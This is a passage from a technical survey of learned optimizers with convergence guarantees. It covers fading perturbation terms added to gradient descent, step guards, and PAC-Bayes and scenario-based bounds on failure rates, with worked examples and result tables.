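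This form excludes some convergent methods. For example, if T(x) = 0 for every x, the sequence x₀, x₀/2, x₀/3, … converges to the fixed point 0, but producing it would require perturbations that shrink like 1/k, and their sum is infinite. This matters little in practice, because the sequence converges far more slowly than the unperturbed method. Martin and Belgioioso also prove that, under a regularity condition, their form can reproduce, near a solution, every method that converges linearly and fast enough. For operators that themselves converge linearly, a related parametrization covers all linearly convergent methods.

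In a small three-dimensional experiment, the task was to find the point in the intersection of a ball and a plane that is closest to a given point. The plane was nearly tangent to the ball, a case in which the standard method advances very slowly. After training on 32 points, the network learned to move along the surface of the ball, and on 1,024 new points it reached moderately accurate solutions within a few iterations. It remains unclear how much the method would gain on problems with thousands of variables.

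### Replacing the inner solver

Häusner, Rudzusika and colleagues (2026), in *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling*, give networks much more freedom but lose the guarantee of convergence. They consider convex objectives in which a quadratic term connects two groups of variables, x and z. The classical method alternates between minimizing over x with z fixed and minimizing over z with x fixed. Each minimization usually requires its own iterative solver, which takes up most of the computing time. The team replaces each minimization with a network that predicts the result.

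Let Δᵏ be the amount by which the two predictions in round k miss the lowest possible objective values. If the objective grows at least quadratically away from its minimizers, in a suitable norm, the excess objective after K rounds is at most

ρᴷΦ₀ + ((1 + α)/α)·(ρᴷ⁻¹Δ¹ + ρᴷ⁻²Δ² + … + Δᴷ)

where Φ₀ depends on the starting point, α is an adjustable constant in the analysis, and ρ < 1. Early errors fade, so the first networks can be crude. If the errors tend to zero, the method converges, but nothing forces a network's errors to do so. If they only stay below some level, the theorem guarantees only that the iterates end up near the optimum. With a growth constant of 1, the remaining gap can be about 16 times the error per round.

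Häusner and colleagues instead bound the expected error after a fixed number of rounds, with high probability over the training data. Their networks filled in missing matrix entries and reconstructed low-dose CT scans 5 to 13 times faster than a conventional inexact solver at the same accuracy, and up to 30 times faster after a short phase of joint training. Running the classical method after the last network would restore convergence, for the same reason that it can safely follow a learned warm start, but each round would again need the slow inner solvers.

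## Parametrizing update rules so that every version converges

Limits on individual steps can exclude good optimizers. Banert and colleagues' limit on deviations from a gradient step, for example, can rule out the single step that minimizes 0.4·x²/2. Some researchers have therefore looked for a formula that covers all convergent update rules and no others. With such a formula, meta-training can use any parameter values, and the resulting optimizer converges even if training stops early or goes badly. The formulas that come closest add a learned term to a hand-designed algorithm and require that term to fade over time.

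### What convergent rules have in common

Liu and colleagues started by assuming that a rule converges and worked out what form it must have. Their rule subtracts dₖ(xₖ, ∇f(xₖ)) from xₖ, where f is convex and L-smooth and dₖ is differentiable with bounded derivatives. They impose two conditions:

- **Fixed point:** at any minimizer x*, where the gradient is zero, the output dₖ(x*, 0) tends to zero as k grows.
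- **Global convergence:** every run converges to a minimizer.

They prove that the steps of any such rule have the form

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − Pₖ∇f(xₖ) − bₖ

where the matrices Pₖ stay bounded and the vectors bₖ tend to zero. Pₖ is a preconditioner, which rescales and mixes the entries of the gradient. Newton's method, for example, uses the inverse of the curvature matrix. The vector bₖ is a bias that can move the point even where the gradient is zero.

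This form comes from comparing the output of dₖ at the current point with its output at the minimizer x* that the run approaches. Because dₖ has bounded derivatives, the difference is a bounded matrix times xₖ − x* plus another bounded matrix, Pₖ, times ∇f(xₖ). The remaining terms make up bₖ, which tends to zero because xₖ approaches x* and dₖ(x*, 0) tends to zero.

Liu and colleagues point out that this form is necessary but not sufficient for convergence. The learned step size of 2.5 fits it, with P = 2.5 and b = 0, but diverges on x²/2. The theorem also excludes less than it seems to, because the steps and gradients both tend to zero in a convergent run, and one can therefore choose any bounded matrices Pₖ and put the remainder into bₖ. The theorem is mainly useful for suggesting a structure for the network.

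The optimizer uses an LSTM to set a separate step size and momentum coefficient for each coordinate. It worked better with biases fixed at zero than with biases output by the LSTM. The learned biases became small within about ten iterations, but nothing forced them to reach zero exactly. Without biases, the optimizer stays at a minimum once it has come to rest there.

The structure helped a great deal in tests under distribution shift, although no theorem guaranteed the results. Liu and colleagues trained the optimizer on 32,000 synthetic problems and tested it on real data. On LASSO problems built from natural images, it converged to machine precision, while two learned optimizers without this structure had trouble getting within 1% of the optimal value. On logistic regression with real datasets, it converged within 100 iterations, more than ten times faster than FISTA, the accelerated version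 of ISTA.

Meta-training this design can be difficult. When Song, Lin and Xu (2025) trained it on ten random problems in *Learning Provably Improves the Convergence of Gradient Descent*, training made poor progress at low learning rates and was unstable at high ones. They then proved that training succeeds on least-squares problems for a narrower version, in which a sufficiently wide network sets only the step sizes. The loss after a fixed number of optimization steps falls geometrically as meta-training continues. The theorem covers only the training problems, not the optimizer's performance on new ones.

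### Gradient descent plus a fading term

Martin and Furieri (2024), in *Learning to optimize with convergence guarantees using nonlinear system theory*, found a form that is also sufficient. It amounts to fixing the preconditioner at a constant η and limiting the total size of the remainder:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η∇f(xₖ) + vₖ, with 0 < η < 1/L and ‖v₀‖² + ‖v₁‖² + ‖v₂‖² + … finite

A sequence is square-summable if its squares have a finite sum. Martin and Furieri prove that if the vₖ are square-summable, the gradients are too, so the gradients tend to zero from any starting point. This holds for any L-smooth function f that is bounded below, convex or not. The proof below uses g for ∇f(xₖ), v for vₖ and c for η(1 − Lη), which is positive because η < 1/L.

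1. L-smoothness limits the next loss:

   f(xₖ₊₁) ≤ f(xₖ) − η‖g‖² + ⟨g, v⟩ + (L/2)‖v − ηg‖²

2. The terms containing both g and v are at most a small multiple of ‖g‖² plus a larger multiple of ‖v‖². With suitable multiples, the inequality becomes

   (c/2)‖g‖² ≤ f(xₖ) − f(xₖ₊₁) + (L + 1/(2c))‖v‖²

3. Add this up over all steps. The losses cancel except for the first and the last, and the last cannot be arbitrarily low. The right-hand side therefore stays bounded, and so does the sum of the squared gradients.

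Expanding the square exactly in the first step, instead of bounding it, shows that any η below 2/L works.

Square-summability is a looser condition than the finite total length that Martin and Belgioioso require for general nonexpansive operators. Perturbations of size 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have an infinite total length, but their squares add up to about 1.64. The conclusion is also weaker, because the gradients tend to zero but the points need not converge. On the function that is flat between −1 and 1, such perturbations can move the optimizer back and forth between the two ends forever.

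The term vₖ can be nonzero where the gradient is zero, so it can push the optimizer off a saddle. In the earlier example x²/2 + cos y, gradient descent from (8, 0) ends at a saddle, but a single perturbation of 0.1 in y sends it to the minimum at (0, π). The theorem allows such a push but does not guarantee that the network will learn it.

The converse has a short proof. Take any algorithm whose steps uₖ and gradients are both square-summable, and set

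vₖ = uₖ + η∇f(xₖ)

The gradient terms cancel, so the formula reproduces the algorithm, and vₖ is square-summable because both of its parts are. The formula therefore covers exactly the algorithms that converge in this sense. It excludes those that converge very slowly, such as an algorithm whose gradients shrink only like 1/√k.

With η = 0.5, the learned jump from 8 to the minimum of the first bowl in the earlier examples, 0.4·x²/2, corresponds to v₀ = −6.4, with every later v equal to zero. On the second bowl, x²/2, the same learned rule corresponds to vₖ = −2xₖ, which gives −16, 24, −36 and so on, and the squares of these values have no finite sum. A network that satisfies the limit on every function can make the jump on the first bowl, but on the second it would eventually have to stop following the divergent rule, and its updates would approach those of gradient descent.

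### A network that always obeys the limit

The limit on v involves infinitely many steps, so no finite test run can confirm that a network obeys it. Martin and Furieri use a network that obeys it for all parameter values. The simplest example has a single trained parameter θ:

zₖ₊₁ = tanh(θ)·zₖ

Since tanh(θ) lies strictly between −1 and 1 for every real θ, z shrinks geometrically and is square-summable. Meta-training can therefore adjust θ by ordinary gradient methods without enforcing a constraint. The theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum rate, though. At θ = 3, z takes about 140 steps to halve, and at θ = 6 it takes about 56,000.

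Martin and Furieri use a recurrent equilibrium network, a larger network with the same property. It receives the starting point x₀ at the first step and zeros after that, so its output decays to zero.

They argue that the optimizer can be the best possible even if v depends only on x₀. This is true for a single function, but their proof constructs a separate v for each f. Moving from x₀ = 8 to the minimum in one step requires v₀ = −6.4 on 0.4·x²/2 and v₀ = −4 on x²/2, and a network whose only input is x₀ cannot output both.

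In practice they let the network see more, by splitting v into a length and a direction:

vₖ = ‖zₖ‖·ωₖ/‖ωₖ‖

The stable network produces zₖ, which determines the length of vₖ. An unrestricted network produces ωₖ, which determines the direction, and it can use all earlier points, losses and gradients. The length of vₖ is ‖zₖ‖ for any ωₖ, so v is still square-summable. But the length depends only on x₀, so this version still cannot solve both bowls in one step. Martin and Belgioioso use the form mρᵏtanh(δₖ), which avoids this problem because it only caps the size of each entry of vₖ. With m = 10, for example, a network that receives the gradient could output −6.4 on one bowl and −4 on the other.

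### Mini-batches and a test on MNIST

For neural network training, Martin and Furieri prove a version that uses one mini-batch at a time. The loss f is a sum of M parts, one per mini-batch, and the method goes through them in a fixed order:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η(gₖ + vₖ), with ‖vₖ‖ ≤ η(C + D‖∇f(xₖ)‖)

Here gₖ is the gradient of the current part, and C and D are constants. The step size η stays fixed during each pass through the data and shrinks between passes. As in the usual proofs for SGD, the step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. Since vₖ is at most proportional to η, the learned term moves the point by at most an amount proportional to η², which becomes negligible next to the gradient step as η shrinks.

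The theorem also assumes that each part is L-smooth and that the gradient of each part is at most A + B‖∇f(x)‖ for some constants A and B. Least-squares regression meets this condition, although it can violate the variance bound in the proof for the loss guard. Under these assumptions, the gradient of the full loss tends to zero. Martin and Furieri do not claim to cover every convergent algorithm here, and they acknowledge that the limit on v may exclude some.

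They tested the method on a single-layer classifier for MNIST digits. Meta-training used runs of 50 steps, tanh activations and batches of 128 images. They then trained new classifiers on held-out images, with initial weights drawn from a different distribution, and also replaced tanh with the sigmoid or the ReLU. They tuned the learning rate of each hand-designed optimizer for each case. The table shows the average test accuracy after 20 steps.

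| Optimizer | tanh | Sigmoid | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 71.7% | 76.1% | 52.7% |
| SGD | 44.9% | 79.7% | 49.8% |
| Nesterov's method | 79.7% | 81.1% | 52.7% |
| RMSprop | 69.4% | 72.8% | 61.1% |
| Unconstrained LSTM | 82.2% | 83.3% | 88.3% |
| Convergent learned optimizer | 87.0% | 86.8% | 86.3% |

The convergent optimizer's advantage over the hand-designed methods was largest early on. By step 300, six times the length of its meta-training runs, its accuracy was about the same as theirs. The unconstrained LSTM was about as accurate as the convergent optimizer, and did better with the ReLU after 20 steps. But the LSTM's updates did not shrink toward zero, and the classifier's weights diverged. This did not happen in any run of the convergent optimizer.

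The ReLU results are encouraging because the 2016 LSTM optimizer failed to generalize to that activation function. But they are not evidence for the theorem, because the ReLU has a kink that makes the loss not L-smooth. Martin and Furieri also report that, with this classifier, the speed of optimizers trained on MNIST did not carry over to other datasets such as Fashion-MNIST, which consists of pictures of clothing.

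### Keeping a linear convergence rate

A theorem that gradients tend to zero is compatible with extremely slow progress. Martin, Manchester and Furieri (2025), in *Learning to Optimize with Guarantees: A Complete Characterization of Linearly Convergent Algorithms*, therefore start from a baseline that converges linearly. This means that its distance to the set of solutions after k steps is at most

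p(k)·γᵏ·(initial distance)

for some γ < 1 and some polynomial p. They add a learned term vₖ that shrinks at the rate γᵏ, again up to a polynomial factor.

The simplest case is a baseline that multiplies the distance by at most γ at every step. If δₖ is the distance after k steps, then

δₖ₊₁ ≤ γδₖ + ‖vₖ‖

Each perturbation shrinks along with the rest of the error after it enters, so by step k every perturbation contributes a term of about the same order, γᵏ, and only the number of terms grows. For example, adding vₖ = 1/2ᵏ to the baseline x → x/2 and starting from 8 gives xₖ = (8 + 2k)/2ᵏ. After ten steps the error is 0.027, compared with 0.008 without the perturbations, but the long-run rate is unchanged.

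Accelerated methods are harder to perturb because their distance to the solution can rise temporarily. Nesterov's method on strongly convex functions is an example. A perturbation at every step could repeatedly trigger such a rise. Martin, Manchester and Furieri therefore apply the learned term only every N steps, where N is large enough that p(N)γᴺ < 1. The guaranteed factor per step then becomes

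p(N)^(1/N)·γ

If p is the constant 10 and γ = 0.9, N must be at least 22. Perturbing every 22 steps gives a guaranteed average factor of 0.9993 per step, which guarantees almost no progress. The factor improves to 0.942 with a perturbation every 50 steps and to 0.921 with one every 100 steps. More frequent perturbation gives the network more control but weakens the worst-case guarantee.

The completeness theorem applies to baselines that reduce the distance at every step and whose update rule T is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that ‖T(x) − T(y)‖ is at most a constant times ‖x − y‖. An algorithm is regular if its steps shrink at the rate at which the baseline converges. Every regular algorithm that also converges at that rate equals the baseline plus some exponentially decaying v. As before, v is the difference between the two algorithms' steps. It decays because both sets of steps shrink.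 The target algorithm's steps shrink because the algorithm is regular, and the baseline's steps from the same points shrink because those points approach the solutions.

The regularity condition excludes algorithms that reach the set of solutions but keep moving within it. If f is constant, every point is a solution, so the rule x → −x is always at a solution but keeps jumping between x and −x. No decaying v can produce these jumps from a baseline that doesn't move.

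Martin, Manchester and Furieri compare their result to the Youla parametrization in control theory, which dates from the 1970s. A controller stabilizes a system if it keeps disturbances from growing. Checking this for each candidate is awkward when searching for a good controller. The Youla parametrization starts from one stabilizing controller and obtains all the others by adding a stable component, so the designer can search over stable components, which are much easier to describe. In their result, the baseline algorithm corresponds to the known controller, and the decaying term corresponds to the stable component.

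Their theorems also cover gradient descent on some non-convex functions and projected gradient descent, which moves each point back into the allowed region after every step. When there are constraints, the learned term must also keep the point inside that region, so a procedure corrects the network's output whenever it would move the point outside.

One experiment added learned terms to Nesterov's method for solving ill-conditioned systems of linear equations, where curvature differs greatly between directions. The learned rule increased the objective at first, but performed better than Nesterov's method overall. An unconstrained LSTM diverged when it ran for more iterations than in training.

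The other experiment used model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first one and then plans again. The system had two state variables, and each plan covered 20 steps. The baseline was projected gradient descent with a step size of about 0.000038. The learned term was trained to reduce the average objective value over 100 optimization steps. Both methods came close to the solution by the end, but the learned one had lower objective values along the way because it quickly moved the control inputs to their limits where necessary. It also controlled the system better over 30 time steps when each plan was limited to a few optimization steps. This test involved some distribution shift, since the controller's actions determined which states it planned from next.

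### How bad the early steps can be

All these theorems constrain what happens in the long run, while the early steps remain almost entirely free. Consider gradient descent with step size 0.5 on x²/2, plus a learned term:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ/2 + vₖ

Let v₀ = 1000 and let every later v be zero. This sequence is square-summable, has a finite total length, and lies below an exponentially decaying curve, so it satisfies all the conditions above. But starting from 8, the optimizer jumps to 1004, and the loss rises from 32 to 504,008. It then moves to 502, 251 and so on, and doesn't get closer to the minimum than its starting point until step 8. It needs 15 steps to bring the distance below 1% of its starting value, while gradient descent alone needs 7.

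The same can happen over a million steps instead of one. Any finite number of perturbations has a finite sum of squares, so the first million can take the optimizer anywhere as long as the later ones shrink fast enough to keep the total finite. A complete parametrization has to allow this because it covers every convergent algorithm, including those that perform terribly at first.

A guaranteed linear rate may not help much when μ/L is tiny. If μ/L is 10⁻⁴, a cap on v that shrinks at gradient descent's guaranteed rate takes about 13,900 steps to halve, which is more than many optimization runs use.

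Sambharya and colleagues make this criticism of asymptotic guarantees, including Martin and Furieri's. They also write that such methods typically try to make progress at every step. This is not true of this approach, which allows the perturbation v₀ = 1000 even though it raises the loss enormously.

The user can limit the damage by capping the total size of v. Martin and Belgioioso show that, near a solution, their optimizer never gets farther away than its starting distance plus the total length of the perturbations. For gradient descent on a convex function, the same bound holds from any starting point, because a gradient step with η below 2/L never increases the distance to a minimizer. In the example, the limit is 8 + 1000 = 1008, close to the 1004 that the optimizer reaches. For non-convex functions, the second step of Martin and Furieri's proof gives a limit on the loss:

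f(xₖ) ≤ f(x₀) + (L + 1/(2c))·(‖v₀‖² + ‖v₁‖² + …)

With L = 1 and η = 0.5, the factor in front of the sum is 3, so if the squared perturbations add up to at most 1, the loss never exceeds its starting value by more than 3.

In the designs with exponentially decaying terms, however, the overall scale of v is a trained parameter with no fixed upper limit unless the user adds one. A tight limit would prevent some of the large early steps that make learned optimizers fast. For instance, jumping from x = 8 to the minimum of 0.4·x²/2 needs a perturbation of 6.4.

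### Whether a guard is still useful

Martin and Furieri write that they do not rely on safeguards because their formula includes all convergent algorithms and no others. Martin and Belgioioso likewise say the 2025 method needs no fallback mechanisms. This is correct if the only goal is convergence in the limit. The method does not have to test each step, so it avoids computing the additional gradients or losses that a guard needs. The network also trains under the same constraints that apply when it is used, whereas Heaton and colleagues recommend adding a guard only after training.

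Both approaches need a suitable step size η for the hand-designed part, and for neural networks η is as hard to choose here as it is for the loss guard's fallback.

Another objection, from Ranjan, Park and Stellato (2026) in *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization*, is that guarantees based on nonlinear system theory bring back the conservatism of worst-case analysis. This is not quite fair to Martin and Furieri's formula, which excludes hardly any useful algorithm. The objection is stronger late in a run, because once v has faded, the optimizer moves at the speed of the baseline, whose step size has to suit the largest curvature in the whole class of problems.

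A guard is still useful for the early steps because it responds to the problem being solved, while a limit on the total size of v applies equally to helpful and harmful perturbations. In the example, the loss guard would reject the jump to 1004 because the loss there is 504,008, compared with 8 at 4. The residual guard would also reject it, because the residual is 502 and the limit is 3.6.

The two approaches are also easy to combine. When a test rejects the learned term, the optimizer can set vₖ to zero and take an ordinary gradient step. Setting terms of a square-summable sequence to zero leaves it square-summable, so the convergence proof still holds, whatever the test is. The mini-batch theorem also holds, since zero always satisfies its limit on v. The test could therefore be a rough comparison of losses on a few mini-batches. Noise in such comparisons can cause the ordinary loss guard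 to make wrong decisions late in training, but here a wrong decision can only accept a perturbation that the theorem already allows.

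## Bounding how often a learned optimizer fails

Another way to get a guarantee is to leave the update rule alone, run the finished optimizer on a random sample of problems, count the failures, and calculate how high the failure rate on new problems could plausibly be. This works for any rule, even an LSTM that nobody understands. But the guarantee is only statistical, and it holds only for new problems from the same distribution as the sample.

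### Counting failures on held-out problems

Suppose an optimizer with frozen weights reaches the required accuracy within 500 steps on all of 250 problems not used in its training. If its true failure rate is p, a random sample of 250 contains no failures with probability (1 − p)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5% at p = 1.2%. So with 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most 1.2%. With five failures in the sample, the bound would be 4.2%.

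The same calculation can set an iteration budget. If the slowest of the 250 runs took 400 steps, then with 95% confidence at most 1.2% of new problems take longer. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Parametric Optimization Problems* (2025) develops this idea, which comes from a field called scenario optimization, and relaxes the basic version to trade accuracy against computing time.

But the 250 problems must not influence the choice of optimizer. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules, each of which fails on 2% of problems, independently of the others. Each has a 0.64% chance of passing all 250 tests, so about six of them will pass every test, and a bound of 1.2% for any of these six would be false. A valid bound has to hold for all 1,000 candidates at once, which means allowing each candidate's bound only a 0.005% chance of being wrong instead of 5%. This raises the bound to 3.9%.

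### PAC-Bayes bounds

Meta-training chooses among infinitely many settings of the weights, so one can't simply count candidates. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replace the count with a measure of how far the data moved the choice. Sambharya and Stellato (2024), in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, use a version that goes back to David McAllester's work in 1998:

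kl(q‖p) ≤ (D + log(N/δ)) / N

- The prior is a probability distribution over the weights that one fixes before seeing the N sampled problems. A bad guess weakens the bound but does not invalidate it.
- The posterior is a distribution over the weights that one chooses after seeing the problems, usually centered on the trained weights. The bound applies to an optimizer that draws its weights at random from the posterior.
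- D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. It is the average, over the posterior, of the logarithm of the posterior probability divided by the prior probability. It is zero if the two distributions are the same.
- q is the failure rate on the N sampled problems and p is the failure rate on new ones, both averaged over the posterior.
- δ is the permitted chance of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the bound is false. For 95% confidence, δ = 0.05.

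The left side measures the gap between the two failure rates:

kl(q‖p) = q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The bound on p is the largest value that satisfies the inequality. A common shortcut is p ≤ q + √(B/2), where B is the right side of the inequality, but it can give a much weaker bound.

If the prior gives 1,000 candidates equal probability and the posterior puts all its probability on one of them, D is log 1000, or about 6.9. With no failures on 250 problems, the bound is then 6.0%, while the shortcut gives 17.6%. The simple count gave 3.9%; the PAC-Bayes bound is looser because it holds for every possible posterior. The table shows the bound for different values of D with no failures and δ = 0.05.

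| Divergence D | Bound from 250 problems | Bound from 50,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4% | 0.03% |
| 6.9 | 6.0% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 35% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 2.0% |

For neural networks, the prior and posterior are usually normal distributions. If both have variance s² in every direction, D is the squared distance between their centers divided by 2s². D is therefore 10 if 20 weights each move by one standard deviation, and 500,000 if a million weights do. A larger s reduces D but adds more noise to the weights, which can make the optimizer fail more often.

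Häusner and colleagues use this formula for their alternating scheme, which has a separate pair of networks for each round. Their prior is a random walk that starts at the untrained weights, and their posterior adds the trained changes between rounds to the same random steps. D is the sum of the squared changes divided by 2s², so it stays small if each pair of networks differs little from the previous pair.

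### Guarantees for a fixed number of iterations

Sambharya and Stellato count a run as a failure if its error is still above a chosen tolerance after k iterations. They begin with hand-designed solvers, which need no PAC-Bayes bound because they were not trained on the sample. The table shows how many iterations it takes to bring the fixed-point residual below 0.01 on 90% of problems.

| Task | Worst-case estimate | Observed | Guaranteed from 1,000 problems |
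|---|---|---|---|
| Removing blur from images | 80,932 | 285 | 362 |
| Tracking a vehicle from noisy positions | 64 million | 144 | 154 |
| Controlling a quadcopter | 83 million | 1,367 | 1,509 |

The worst-case bounds are far too pessimistic for planning. The statistical bounds are close to the solvers' actual performance and hold with a probability of at least 99%, but they need enough samples. At 99.99% confidence, the level the team used for a single failure rate, a solver that succeeds on every sampled problem could still have a failure rate of up to 63% with ten problems, 9.4% with 100, and 1% with 1,000. Running more iterations cannot reduce these limits to zero, so for solvers that provably converge, the team switches to the worst-case theorem after enough iterations for it to give the better bound.

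For learned optimizers, training adjusts the center and spread of the posterior to minimize the PAC-Bayes bound directly. One test was sparse coding with 50,000 training problems and ten iterations. The next table shows the error that each method stays below on 90% of problems, measured as squared error divided by the squared size of the hidden vector. TiLISTA and GLISTA are variants of LISTA, and the weight counts follow from their update formulas.

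| Method | Trained weights | Observed error | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISTA | none | 98% | – |
| FISTA | none | 69% | – |
| LISTA | 3.9 million | 74% | 100% |
| TiLISTA | 131,092 | 0.09% | 0.16% |
| ALISTA | 20 | 0.11% | 0.32% |
| GLISTA | 50 | 0.008% | 0.013% |

The guarantees for the last three methods are far better than the observed results of the hand-designed ones. LISTA's guarantee is worthless, since an output of all zeros also has an error of 100%. Sambharya and Stellato attribute this to its many weights, which make the divergence term large and hard to optimize. LISTA's observed error was also worse than FISTA's, although LISTA normally performs much better than it did here. Training it to have a good bound apparently kept it from learning much. So this approach restricts the optimizer in practice, even though the theorem applies to any update rule.

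They also tested MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which meta-trains a network's initial weights so that a few gradient steps adapt it to a new task. Each task was to learn a sine curve from five points. The bound guaranteed that on 87% of new tasks, the curve learned after ten steps would be within 1 of the true curve at every test point. An ordinary pretrained network met this standard on about 33%. The bound did not require a theory of how the meta-trained network learns. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) reviews similar bounds that roboticists derive for control policies.

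### From observable conditions to convergence

Convergence is harder to certify than a small error after k steps, because no finite run can establish it. An optimizer could approach a minimum for a million steps and then leave. Sucker and Ochs, in a 2024 preprint that they revised in 2025, get around this by bounding the probability of other properties that imply convergence. They take these from a 2013 theorem by Attouch, Bolte and Svaiter. A run converges to a stationary point if, for some positive constants a and b, every step satisfies

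1. sufficient decrease: f(xₖ₊₁) + a‖xₖ₊₁ − xₖ‖² ≤ f(xₖ)
2. relative error: ‖∇f(xₖ₊₁)‖ ≤ b‖xₖ₊₁ − xₖ‖

and the points also stay within some bounded region. Where f has kinks, a generalized gradient replaces ∇f.

The function f has to be continuous, bounded below, and a Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz function. This means that near any point x̄, wherever f(x) is slightly above f(x̄),

φ′(f(x) − f(x̄))·‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ 1

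for some increasing concave function φ with φ(0) = 0. The PL inequality is the case φ(t) = √(2t/μ). But PL compares f with its global minimum everywhere, while this condition is only local, so it allows saddles and poor local minima. Sucker and Ochs note that most functions in practice satisfy it.

Because f is bounded below, sufficient decrease makes the sum of squared step lengths finite. The step lengths therefore tend to zero, and by the relative-error condition, so do the gradients. The Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz condition then prevents the iterates from drifting indefinitely among points with small gradients.

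Two examples by Sucker and Ochs show that sufficient decrease alone does not guarantee convergence to a stationary point. On f(x, y) = x²/2 + y²/2, a rule that shrinks x by 10% per step and never changes y satisfies sufficient decrease with a = 9.5. From (8, 8) it converges to (0, 8), where the gradient norm is 8. This violates the relative-error condition, because the steps shrink to zero and the gradient does not. In the other example, f(x) = e⁻ˣ and the steps are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Both conditions hold, but x grows without bound.

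Every run that meets all the conditions converges, so the share of such runs is at most the share of runs that converge. Sucker and Ochs apply a PAC-Bayes bound to the runs that violate the conditions. With probability at least 1 − δ,

P(convergence) ≥ 1 − Φ(q + (D + log(1/δ))/λ)

where q is the share of violations on the N sampled problems and Φ is a correction:

Φ(t) = (1 − e^(−λt/N)) / (1 − e^(−λ/N))

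The user picks the number λ > 0 in advance. A small λ makes the penalty for D large, while a large λ makes the correction large. For example, with N = 250, q = 10%, D = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound on violations is 27% for λ = 25, 16% for λ = 150, and 35% for λ = 1,000. For large N and a suitable λ, Φ(t) is close to t, so the guaranteed convergence rate is roughly the observed share of good runs minus (D + log(1/δ))/λ. (The paper prints a plus sign in this approximation, but the theorem implies a minus.)

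### Two experiments and what they certify

Sucker and Ochs first tested their learned optimizer on quadratic functions of 200 variables with randomly chosen curvature ranges. One part of a neural network chose the direction of each step and another chose its size, with no restriction on either. The learned optimizer converged much faster than the heavy-ball method, a momentum method, run with the best settings for the worst case. The PAC-Bayes bound guaranteed convergence on about 75% of problems. The observed rate was substantially higher, because many runs converged despite violating the conditions.

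In the second experiment, the learned optimizer trained a small ReLU network with 351 parameters to fit noisy samples of polynomials, using all 50 data points at every step. It reduced the loss faster than Adam, whose step size the team had tuned over 100 values. Here the bound guaranteed convergence on about 92% of problems.

These percentages depend on how long Sucker and Ochs checked the conditions, which was 500 steps for the quadratics and a few hundred for the networks. They list this first among their method's drawbacks. This drawback is serious because a and b can be any positive numbers. In any finite run that keeps moving, setting b to the largest gradient divided by the smallest step satisfies the relative-error condition. Sucker and Ochs note this and check only sufficient decrease on the quadratics. But if the loss falls at every step, a finite run also satisfies sufficient decrease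 for some a. The rule that converges to (0, 8) would therefore pass a 500-step check.

Fixing a and b in advance for all problems would make the check much more informative. Combining the two conditions and adding up over K steps shows that the smallest squared gradient is then at most

b²(f(x₀) − inf f)/(aK)

A PAC-Bayes bound on how often runs meet the conditions with these constants would give a guarantee for K steps, but not for the limit as the number of steps goes to infinity.

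Sucker and Ochs also measured how close the second optimizer came to a stationary point. They estimated that point by running gradient descent for 50,000 steps from where the optimizer stopped, with a step size of 10⁻⁶. The step sizes add up to only 0.05, so in a direction with curvature 1 these steps remove about 5% of the remaining error. The estimated point will often lie close to where the optimizer stopped even if no true stationary point is nearby, so a small measured distance is weak evidence of convergence.

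Another weakness is that the bound covers the failure rate averaged over the posterior, but the team ran only the posterior's most probable setting of the weights. If that setting has probability 0.5, its failure rate could be twice the average.

Meeting the conditions took a lot of extra training. Ordinary meta-training for 150,000 iterations produced a fast optimizer, but its loss rose too often for a useful bound. The team then trained it in blocks of 1,000 iterations, keeping a block only if it increased the share of good runs and stopping when that share reached about 90%. They warn that this procedure may not work in other cases. They used 500 problems to construct the prior, another 500 to check the training blocks, and a separate 250 for the final bound. Since the prior already contained well-trained optimizers, the last step needed to move only a short distance from it, which helps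 explain how 250 problems could give a tight bound. A plain held-out test would have given a similar result. If 225 of 250 new problems pass, the true pass rate is at least about 86%, with 95% confidence.

### Does a guard cost more than it protects?

Sucker and Ochs present their theorem as a way to avoid safeguards, which they think push a learned optimizer's performance toward that of hand-designed methods. *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees* (2024), which Sucker and Ochs wrote with Jalal Fadili, makes the related argument that when an update rule is too complex to analyze, one cannot expect worst-case guarantees and has to settle for statistical ones.

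The evidence for the first claim is thin. The two experiments compare the learned optimizer with heavy-ball and Adam, not with a guarded version of itself. In tests by Heaton and colleagues, Safe-L2O's guard rejected no steps on the training distribution, so there it added some computation but did not reduce progress per step. The method of Sucker and Ochs is also biased toward hand-designed behavior, because it counts any run in which the loss rises even once as a failure. The LSTM optimizer of Vítků and colleagues, which has to raise the loss at first, would get a guarantee of about 0% however reliably it converged. The residual guard can at least allow such a start if the user sets its reference value high enough.

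The claim is more convincing where no good worst-case theory exists. The 92% result is for a loss that is neither smooth nor convex, and the theorems for both guards exclude such losses. The method doesn't suit mini-batch training, where noise often makes the loss rise, but Sucker and Ochs expect their general approach to work there with different conditions.

A small failure rate can also be too high. A quadcopter controller may solve 100 problems in one short flight. If each solution independently has a 1% chance of being too inaccurate, about 63% of flights will contain at least one inaccurate solution. The problems within a real flight are not independent, since each solution affects the quadcopter's position and therefore the next problem. Sambharya and Stellato made their sample independent by drawing problems at random from a large pool of simulated flights, so their guarantee covers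 a random problem from the pool, not a whole flight.

Distribution shift is the strongest argument for worst-case guarantees. On bowls whose curvature is spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.7, the learned step size of 2.5 always converges, so 250 tests produce no failures and a bound of 1.2%. If the range later shifts to between 0.5 and 1.3, the same rule diverges on 62.5% of problems, which no one could have predicted from the old bound. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 converges on every bowl in both ranges, and so does a guarded optimizer that falls back on it. Worst-case guarantees also depend on an assumption about future problems, here that the curvature stays below 4, but this is much weaker than assuming that the distribution never changes.

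### Guarantees that allow some shift

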